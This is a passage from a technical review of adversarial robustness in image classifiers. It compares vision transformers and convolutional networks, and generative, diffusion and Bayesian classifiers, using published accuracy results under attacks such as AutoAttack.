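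*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) also used AutoAttack, testing publicly available models on 1,000 ImageNet images with budgets measured on a 0–1 pixel scale. S and B are two sizes of ViT, the standard vision transformer. Like ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. The table gives percentage accuracy.

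| Model | Unaltered | Projected gradient descent, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 77.6 | 55.4 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B on top of a ResNet | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 73.8 | 41.9 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 | 0.2 |

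The standard transformers did best at a perturbation budget of 0.001, but that is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, too small for an 8-bit image to record. At 0.01, or about 2.5 steps, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every model in the table to zero.

Attention does not explain the ranking well even at the smallest perturbation budget. Swin, which uses attention, kept only 7.9% accuracy, while MLP-Mixer kept 34.5% without it. This gap does not appear under projected gradient descent alone, where the two models' accuracies were within two points of each other.

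The models also differed in size and training. ViT-S had 49 million parameters and was pretrained on 14 million images, while the ResNet-50 had 25 million parameters and no pretraining. Another ViT-B in the same study kept 59.8% accuracy at 0.001, 20 points more than the one in the table. It was trained from scratch on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

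Shao and colleagues also compared guarantees from randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two labels have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, no L2 perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. With $\sigma$ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.8 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.27. In practice the guarantee holds with high probability, because the method estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ from samples.

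At a radius of 0.5, the method certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. A separately trained network removed the noise from each model's input, and Shao and colleagues found this network harder to train for ResNets. After denoising, ViT-S was 17 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on noisy images, which may account for the whole difference between their certified percentages.

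At larger budgets, ordinary training left neither class with any robustness. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked transformers, ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pretrained on large collections, with L-infinity budgets of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. The version of projected gradient descent used in AutoAttack reduced all 15 models to 0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack left the larger Big Transfer model with 85.2% accuracy and the largest transformer with 56.3%, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have concluded that convolutional networks were more robust.

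### Matching size and accuracy

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that the early studies compared small convolutional networks with large transformers. They trained two models of similar size, ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) and the transformer DeiT-S (22 million), on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The two were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

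In Bai and colleagues' matched comparison, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 and the ResNet kept 17.8%, a gap of about four points. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of about 30 points between their ResNet-50 and a version of DeiT-S trained partly to imitate another network, which kept 43.1%. At 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, both of Bai and colleagues' models had zero accuracy.

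The ResNet and the transformer were then trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255, using one-step attacks to save time. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet kept 26.4% accuracy and the transformer 35.5%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU units with GELU closed the gap by raising its accuracy to 35.5%. The abrupt change in a ReLU's slope makes its gradients less useful for adversarial training.

The recipes did not match completely, because each class trained poorly with the other's. AdamW made adversarial training of the ResNet collapse, and heavy augmentation made it unstable. The transformer's training also collapsed when heavy augmentation began at full strength, and succeeded only when the augmentation grew stronger over the first ten epochs. With the ResNet's recipe, the transformer's accuracy against a 100-step projected gradient descent attack fell from 40.3% to 31.9%.

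A matched comparison can mean giving both models the same training recipe or giving each the recipe that suits it. Shao and colleagues defended their use of separately tuned models by arguing that a common recipe may favour one class. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark that also aligned the training settings, reached the opposite conclusion from Bai and colleagues, finding transformers and MLP-Mixers more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial perturbations. The ambiguity about what counts as matched may explain the disagreement.

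### Better recipes for adversarial training

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, suspected that heavy augmentation hurt transformers in adversarial training, because adversarial perturbations already make the training images hard. Their recipe uses only light augmentation, raises the perturbation budget gradually over the first ten epochs, and applies ten times the usual weight decay. They tested it on full ImageNet with four architectures of 22 to 29 million parameters. Among them, XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between features instead of patches, and PoolFormer replaces attention with averaging. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

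| Architecture | Usual transformer recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| DeiT-S | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Training collapsed | 44.4% |
| PoolFormer-M12 (weight decay not increased) | 34.1% | 34.7% |

Of the 13 points that XCiT gained, 9.4 came from lighter augmentation, 3.0 from weight decay and 0.7 from gradually increasing the perturbation budget. Both transformers did worse than Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU units when trained with the usual recipe, but better when trained with the light one. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, gained the most and performed best. AutoAttack's score-based attack did not fool XCiT on any image that had survived the gradient attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

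Rankings also depended on the data. With heavy augmentation, XCiT-S12 beat DeiT-S by 21 points under a gradient attack on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, but lost by four points on all 1,000. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) found that adversarially trained transformers had an advantage on larger photographs but not on the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

### Changing one component at a time

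Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, made the most useful comparison for separating the effects of architecture and training. Besides ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, they trained an "isotropic" ConvNeXt, which has the layout of a ViT but uses convolutions in place of attention. Their baseline used light augmentation and 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. They then added three improvements in turn, the first of which was to start from a network already trained on unaltered ImageNet images. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

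| Model | Starting recipe | With ordinary pretraining | With heavy augmentation too | With 300 epochs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
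| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Replacing attention with convolutions made almost no difference when the models had patch stems. ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt stayed within 0.7 points of each other at every stage. With convolutional stems, attention helped by 1 to 2.5 points. When all three models had patch stems, the ordinary ConvNeXt beat the other two by more than four points in the last column. It starts with 4 by 4 pixel patches and shrinks the image gradually. This layout seems to matter more than whether a model uses attention, although the ordinary ConvNeXt also has about 28% more parameters.

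These results also qualify the advice of Debenedetti and colleagues. Heavy augmentation added about five points for ConvNeXt when training started from a working classifier, but it made training fail when the weights were random, as it had in their experiments. It had almost no effect on ViT-S at 50 epochs, while longer training added four to five points.

The two classes were robust to different attacks. Singh and colleagues trained larger versions of both for 250 epochs, again only against L-infinity attacks. Each had a convolutional stem and about 88 million parameters.

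| Attack and budget | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 54.7% | 56.1% |
| L2, 2 | 56.3% | 49.1% |
| L1, 75 | 32.1% | 23.3% |

The transformer's accuracy was slightly lower under attacks in the norm used for training but seven to nine points higher in the other two, so Singh and colleagues did not name an overall winner. The stem also had a large effect on accuracy in these other norms. With the starting recipe, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under L2 attack from 28.9% to 40.2% but added only half a point under L-infinity attack, and Singh and colleagues could not explain why.

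The size of the test images also affects these comparisons. Singh and colleagues trained their models on images 224 pixels wide, but the models were most robust on images 256 or 288 pixels wide. Larger images give an L-infinity attacker more pixels to change, but they also made the models more accurate. Enlarging the images to 256 pixels raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under attack from 56.1% to 57.3%, a gain almost as large as the gap between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

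### Larger models and smaller datasets

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced the broad benchmark ARES-Bench. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues confirm the ARES-Bench results for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, again at a perturbation size of 4/255.

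| Model | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L both ranked among the top 24 ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025. Swin-L, a transformer of almost the same size as ConvNeXt-L, led it by 2.2 points, or 22 images, which could partly be chance. The base-sized versions that Singh and colleagues list from a concurrent study were even closer, at 56.2% for Swin and 55.8% for ConvNeXt. ResNet-101 was far behind, but it is smaller and was trained on a shorter schedule with a different optimizer.

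A single number for an architecture can be misleading. ViT-B scored 49.7% here, but other adversarially trained versions with the original patch stem ranged from 43.0% to 53.5% in Singh and colleagues' comparison.

Many users have too few images to train a robust model from scratch, so they adapt a pretrained one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets with two forms of adversarial training, tuning the settings separately for each combination. It tested each adapted network on unaltered images, L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and ordinary corruptions such as blur. A convolutional network did best on all six datasets.

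The best overall model, a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary pretraining on a large version of ImageNet, averaged 66% accuracy over all these tests. A hybrid with both convolution and attention came second with 62%. Among the smallest models, of 5 to 10 million parameters, hybrids were the strongest. The best choice also depended on the extent of the adaptation. Networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places when adaptation lasted only five epochs or changed only the final layer, but the best of them came ninth after 50 epochs of full training.

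### Attacks on whole patches

A patch attacker changes only a few small areas of the image, but changes them as much as necessary, so the perturbation is visible.

DeiT-S's apparent advantage over ResNet-50 against a patch attack tested by Bai and colleagues came from its training augmentation. The attack pastes up to four textured patches over at most 10% of the image. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but only DeiT-S had been trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another. ResNet-50 reached 49.1% when trained with CutMix and 52.4% with a second augmentation added.

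*Patch-Fool* (2022) introduced an attack that selects and alters a single image patch to disrupt a transformer's attention layers. Transformers were consistently more vulnerable to this attack than convolutional networks.

The attention formula suggests why. If all 196 patches of an image have equal scores $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, each gets a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one patch's score by 6, its weight in what the other patches receive becomes $e^6/(e^6+195)$, or about 67%. Tiny pixel changes may not raise a score that much, but rewriting the whole patch is much more likely to. In the early layers of a convolutional network, the same patch would affect only its neighbours.

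Variants of Patch-Fool that spread the changes over more patches or limited their strength changed the ranking of the two classes. The ranking therefore depends on how the attacker may distribute the perturbation, just as it depends on the norm. Some of the difference may also come from the attack itself, because Patch-Fool was designed around attention and is probably closer to optimal on transformers than on convolutional networks.

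### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as shading, and high frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, such as fine texture. Shao and colleagues built perturbations with projected gradient descent, removed either the high or the low frequencies from them, and added what remained to the image. The table gives percentage accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01.

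| Model | Unaltered | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B on top of a ResNet | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

High-frequency perturbations caused most of the accuracy loss in every model, but ViT-B was much more robust to them than the others. Putting a ResNet in front of ViT-B removed this robustness. Shao and colleagues concluded that convolutional layers pick up fine patterns that help accuracy but are easy to disturb, much like the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

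The filter was applied only after the perturbations had been made, so the experiment did not test attacks aimed at one frequency band. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, designed attacks that target frequencies directly. They found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on low frequencies and on phase (the positions of the waves), which can make them more vulnerable to such attacks.

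In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated adversarial examples and then blurred them by different amounts. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks classified heavily blurred adversarial and ordinary images with nearly the same accuracy. With less blur, their accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on ordinary ones even when only low frequencies remained, so blurring would protect them less.

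The frequencies a network is sensitive to can depend on its training as well as its architecture. In adversarially trained convolutional networks, low and middle frequencies also separated adversarial from ordinary images.

### The size of each effect

Singh and colleagues' experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each factor matters for adversarially trained ImageNet models at 4/255.

| Change | Gain in accuracy under AutoAttack |
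|---|---|
| Full training recipe instead of the starting one | 11 to 14 points |
| About 88 million parameters instead of 23 to 29 million | 7 to 9 points |
| ConvNeXt instead of ViT, both with patch stems | 4 to 5 points |
| ConvNeXt instead of ViT, both with convolutional stems | 1 to 4 points |
| Attention instead of convolution in the same layout | 0 to 2.5 points |

The evidence on whether pretraining on more data improves robustness is mixed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it helped ordinarily trained models, while Shao and colleagues saw no benefit. Singh and colleagues gained four to ten points by starting adversarial training from an ordinary ImageNet classifier, but starting from one pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k brought no further gain.

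Some architectural details matter more than the choice of class. Bai and colleagues gained nine points in a ResNet-50 by changing only the activation function. These results are evidence against attributing the vulnerability to either convolution or attention. They fit an explanation based on training better, because the same architectures score zero after ordinary training and around 50% after good adversarial training. Even the best model here misclassified more than a third of the images under attack.

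The effects also interact, so the gains do not simply add up. A new training recipe could therefore reverse a small difference between the two model classes. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 regularization method by Dingeto and Kim that made transformers more robust than convolutional networks. It also notes that such comparisons are largely empirical and do not analyze how attention affects what a model learns during adversarial training.

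## Tests of generative and Bayesian classifiers

Convolutional networks and vision transformers learn to tell labels apart, but they don't learn what images with each label look like. Their training therefore puts little constraint on how they label unnatural inputs. A generative classifier does learn this, as a distribution $p(x|y)$ for each label $y$, and classifies by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

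Here $p(y)$ is how common the label is, and $p(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all labels. The model has to account for the whole image, so a faint pattern should have less influence on the answer. It also computes $p(x)$, which should be low for unnatural inputs, so it can reject such inputs instead of labeling them.

Suppose cat photographs usually have a log-likelihood of −3,000 under the cat model, give or take 100. An altered cat photograph scores −3,400 under the cat model and −3,380 under the dog model. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule favours "dog" by about 500 million to one. But both scores are far below normal, so the classifier can reject the photograph.

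The spam filters that researchers evaded in 2004 were also generative classifiers. They used naive Bayes, which models real e-mail poorly because it treats words as independent, so those attacks don't show whether a better generative model would be harder to fool.

### Analysis by synthesis on MNIST

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model for each digit. Each has a decoder $G_y$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. To classify an image $x$, their analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS) looks for the $z$ that gives the best score for each digit,

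$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - K(z)\right],$$

and picks the digit with the highest score. The penalty $K(z)$ grows as $z$ moves away from typical values. A second network could guess $z$ directly, but an attacker could fool that network. The model therefore tries 8,000 random values of $z$ per digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

The score depends mostly on the distance from the image to the closest image each decoder can generate. Without the penalty, the half-gap guarantee for 1-nearest-neighbour therefore applies, with generated images in place of training examples. With the penalty, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.69, assuming the search always finds the closest generated image.

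The search over $z$ makes gradients hard to compute, so Schott and colleagues used estimated gradients, transferred examples and label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack. They also designed an attack for this model that moves the image in small steps towards a drawing of the most likely wrong digit. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table gives the median of these perturbations, followed by accuracy at a fixed budget.

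| Model | Unaltered | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Same, with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
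| ABS, with rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS was the most robust model in L2, but it kept only 8% accuracy under L-infinity attack. Rounding every pixel to black or white gave ABS the largest median adversarial perturbation in L-infinity. Much of that gain does not require a generative model, since rounding also raised the ordinary network's median from 0.08 to 0.34. In L0, rounding barely helped the ordinary network, and attacks had to change at least twice as many pixels to fool either version of ABS as to fool any other model.

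Most perturbations that fooled ABS made the digit look more like the other class, often so much that a person would hesitate between the two. Some of these images may therefore not be adversarial examples in the strict sense. Fooling the adversarially trained network also required visible changes, but they made little sense to a person.

Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and tried to create images that each model would label with at least 90% confidence. This worked on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks but not on ABS. A preliminary version of ABS for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

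### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, avoided the slow search by using a network to propose values of $z$. In their most robust design, $z$ generates both the image and the label:

$$p(x,y,z) = p(z)\,p(x|z)\,p(y|z).$$

The tests used MNIST and only the aeroplane and frog classes from CIFAR-10, because two of the generative models were less than 50% accurate on the full ten-class dataset.

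The generative models were generally more robust than discriminative models built from similar parts. On the aeroplane and frog images, the best design kept 65.6% accuracy under projected gradient descent at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. But an attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step to the next, reduced this to 37.6%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, switching to the momentum attack reduced accuracy from 30.8% to 5.0%. Such large gaps suggest that projected gradient descent was getting stuck.

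Li and colleagues also rejected images whose likelihood fell below a threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered training images. This test caught attacks on MNIST once the perturbation reached 0.3. It missed attacks on the photographs at 0.1, even though the changes were visible.

To classify all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they replaced the pixels with features from VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an adaptive attack that broke both this model and the MNIST one. Each label's score had four parts, but only one, which measured how well $z$ predicted the label, differed much between labels. Attacking that part alone, and averaging over 100 random values of $z$ instead of 10, reduced accuracy to below 5% on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

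A detector that flagged unusual label probabilities caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. A second CIFAR-10 attack, which altered each image until its VGG16 features resembled those of an image from another class, fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

The model's decisions came almost entirely from its label predictor, so these attacks don't refute the argument for classifying by $p(x|y)$. ABS uses a separate decoder for each digit instead of a label predictor. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves open whether similar attacks would work on ABS.

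### Likelihood on photographs

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain why a model trained to maximize likelihood may learn little about labels. If an image has one of ten equally common labels, knowing the label saves at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, when encoding the image. Their model used more than 10,000 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image. Ignoring the label therefore barely lowers the likelihood, but it makes the model useless as a classifier.

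The classifier was a flow model, a reversible network that computes likelihoods exactly. Trained on likelihood alone, it classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The best version, which gave more weight to the label during training, reached 84.0%.

Even this model could not recognize a wrong label by its likelihood. One of ten labels gets a probability of at least 99.999% if its log-likelihood is about 14 higher than each of the others. The log-likelihoods of ordinary images differ by much more than that, so an image paired with the wrong label still has a likelihood in the normal range.

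Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier and its likelihood detector together. They started the Boundary Attack from a real image of the target class and restricted it to images the detector accepted. The attack never succeeded on MNIST within an L2 budget of 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 0.13. That is about a quarter of RobustBench's budget, and the attack succeeded even though the detector was strict enough to reject 21% of unaltered test images.

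Blending pairs of images from different classes showed why. On MNIST, the model assigned low likelihoods to blends partway between the two digits, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted all blends, and their average likelihood was slightly higher than that of real images.

Fetaya and colleagues next replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but blends of these images had high likelihoods, as blends of CIFAR-10 images did. This supports the explanation that the detector failed because of the data, since the digits that determine the label had not changed. Fetaya and colleagues did not report attacks on these images.

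Fetaya and colleagues also proved that a nearly perfect generative model can still have undetectable adversarial examples. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and their inputs have 500 dimensions. Nearly all of A lies in a shell between radius 1 and 1.1, with 0.1% inside the ball of radius 1. Nearly all of B lies between radius 2 and 3, with a millionth inside that ball. An input inside the ball therefore almost certainly belongs to A.

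Suppose a model describes B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1. This is almost correct, because in 500 dimensions nearly all of that ball's volume is in the outer shell. But the model gives A so little density inside the inner ball that, under the model, B is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ times as likely as A there. An attacker can move almost any A input inwards by at most 0.1 and get a confident wrong answer. The move raises the model's $p(x)$, so rejecting inputs with low $p(x)$ doesn't help.

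### Classification by denoising error

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise. If someone trains it with labels, it can also classify images:

1. Add known random noise to the image.
2. For each label, run the network on the noisy image and that label to predict the noise.
3. Measure the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat over many noise levels and choose the label with the lowest average error.

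With noise $\eta$, noisy image $x_t$ at noise level $t$, network prediction $\hat\eta$ and weights $w_t$, equally common labels have probabilities

$$p(y|x) \propto \exp\left(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\left[w_t\,\|\hat\eta(x_t,t,y)-\eta\|_2^2\right]\right).$$

This is an approximation to Bayes' rule, because the average error only gives a lower bound on $\log p(x|y)$, up to a small constant.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible diffusion model for a fixed set of images. Used as a classifier, the model assigns an input to a class by its distance from weighted averages of that class's images, much like a smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier. It kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but the fixed set included the test images, so each attacked image was still close to its unaltered copy. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier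 also scores 100% on attacked training images for the same reason.

Chen and colleagues added a step called likelihood maximization to their real classifier. This step adjusts each pixel value by up to 8/255 to reduce the denoising error, without using a label. The table gives percentage accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Model | Unaltered | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBGC, an earlier generative classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
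| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximization | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Network adversarially trained in L-infinity | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 |

Generative classifiers are not necessarily robust. SBGC computes likelihoods with a score-based model, which is closely related to a diffusion model, yet it had zero accuracy under both attacks. The plain diffusion classifier did much better without adversarial training, but under L-infinity attack it was only about half as accurate as the adversarially trained network.

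The 75.7% figure is less certain than the 35.9%. AutoAttack can use the plain classifier's gradients directly, but likelihood maximization makes gradients computationally demanding. Chen and colleagues therefore computed gradients as if likelihood maximization left the image unchanged. With one adjustment step, accuracy was 69.9% using this shortcut and 69.5% using the exact gradient. They did not have enough memory to repeat the check with the five steps used for the main result.

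*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports similar robustness for a classifier made from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The classifier kept 79.5% accuracy under an L-infinity version of AutoAttack that reduced a WideResNet's accuracy to zero.

Adversarial training also works on generative classifiers. In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) found that an adversarially trained generative classifier was about as robust as an ordinary classifier of similar capacity against perturbations of limited size, and much more robust against perturbations larger than those used in training.

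### Guarantees for diffusion classifiers

A diffusion classifier averages over random noise, so its output cannot change arbitrarily fast as the image changes. Chen, Dong and colleagues proved a limit on this rate in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024). If each label's probability can change by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance, and the top two probabilities differ by $g$, no perturbation shorter than $g/(2L)$ can change the predicted label.

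They obtained stronger guarantees by classifying images that already contained Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, they certified over 80% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5. No future attack can lower these figures. The figure at 0.5 is not far below the 77.0% accuracy of the plain diffusion classifier under attack at the same radius.

The guarantee is weaker for L-infinity attacks. On an image with 3,072 values, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only about 2.3/255, which is too small to confirm the 75.7% accuracy at 8/255.

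These classifiers are also slow. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that the version with likelihood maximization takes several hundred times as much computation as a fast purifier, which uses a diffusion model to clean an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

### Later attacks on purification

Recent adaptive attacks have mostly targeted purifiers. Chen and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of one purifier, DiffPure, from a reported 71.3% to 44.5% by using exact gradients and averaging over its randomness. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) later argued that such averaging can make an attack ineffective, and proposed concentrating the attack on the random purifications that are easiest to attack.

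Tests that submit each adversarial example only once can overstate the robustness of a randomized defence. If the defence fails on an image 20% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that purification collapses when the evaluation counts such repeated attempts and uses correct gradients.

*TARO* (2026) tested two standard purifiers on CIFAR-10 against a low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, and both fell to 0.0% accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than an ordinary norm, so this result isn't comparable with accuracy at 8/255. The purifier *TARO* proposes was much more robust to the same attack.

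A plain diffusion classifier has no purifier to attack, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood maximization, which added 40 points to their L-infinity result, is a form of purification. That gain is therefore the most doubtful part of the robustness they report. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still lists adversarial robustness as a strength of generative classifiers, but notes that the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training.

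### Conditions for an ideal Bayesian network

A Bayesian neural network applies Bayes' rule to the network's weights instead of to the labels. It is usually a discriminative classifier. Training produces a probability distribution over weights $w$ given the data $D$, and the prediction averages over that distribution:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw.$$

The networks should agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement could reveal an attack. The usual measure of disagreement is

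$$I = H[y|x,D] - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H[y|x,w]\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction. If half the networks are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog", $I$ is one bit. If every network gives each label 50%, the average prediction is the same but $I$ is zero, because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a continuous Bayesian network has no adversarial examples under two conditions:

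- It classifies every training example with certainty and gives the same answer after any transformation that leaves the correct label unchanged.
- Its disagreement $I$ is high everywhere outside small balls around the training examples and their transformed copies.

In the proof, each of these examples has a ball around it in which the prediction stays correct and confident, because the network is continuous. Outside the balls, high disagreement rules out a confident prediction, so the network cannot be confidently wrong on any input.

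On the concentric spheres that Gilmer and colleagues studied, a network unaffected by rotation would need only one training example from each sphere. For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label, so nobody can be sure that a real network meets the first condition. Gal and Smith also stress that they did not prove an ideal network exists.

Their definition of an adversarial example requires a confident answer. An input altered to turn a confident correct answer into an uncertain wrong one doesn't count, although it would lower robust accuracy as defined here. The balls can also be tiny, in which case an attacker could make the network uncertain about almost any image.

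### Attacks on sampled networks

Gal and Smith approximated the ideal Bayesian classifier on artificial MNIST-like digits with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow way to sample weights. The table shows how often an attack with momentum changed the label, and how often random noise of the same size did.

| Largest change per pixel | Bayesian network, attack | Bayesian network, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
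|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack was only slightly more effective than random noise against the Bayesian network. This network did better than the ordinary one under attack, but noise alone changed its predicted label far more often.

The attack may also have been too weak. It computed each gradient from one newly drawn network, but the gradient of the averaged prediction is the average of all the networks' gradients. These largely cancel when they point in different directions. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 1/50 of the standard deviation across networks. If the gradients are Gaussian, one network's gradient has the same sign as the average 50.8% of the time. Averaging the gradients of 2,500 networks raises this to 84%.

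A small average gradient proves robustness only if it stays small throughout the perturbation budget. If it is small only at the original image, the attack may fail because of gradient masking. In practice, a Bayesian classifier averages a limited number of networks, and an attacker who knows them can compute the exact gradient of their average. A stronger test would attack that average directly and also run a label-only attack.

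Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for large datasets, so many researchers approximate it with dropout. They keep randomly switching off units after training and treat each run as a different network. Gal and Smith found that this approximation violates the second condition. Their dropout network had "holes", regions far from the training data where its runs agreed confidently. They searched for these holes and produced meaningless images that the network labelled with high confidence. Combining several separately trained dropout networks closed some of the holes.

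## Re-evaluations of capsule, spiking, binarized and other unusual networks

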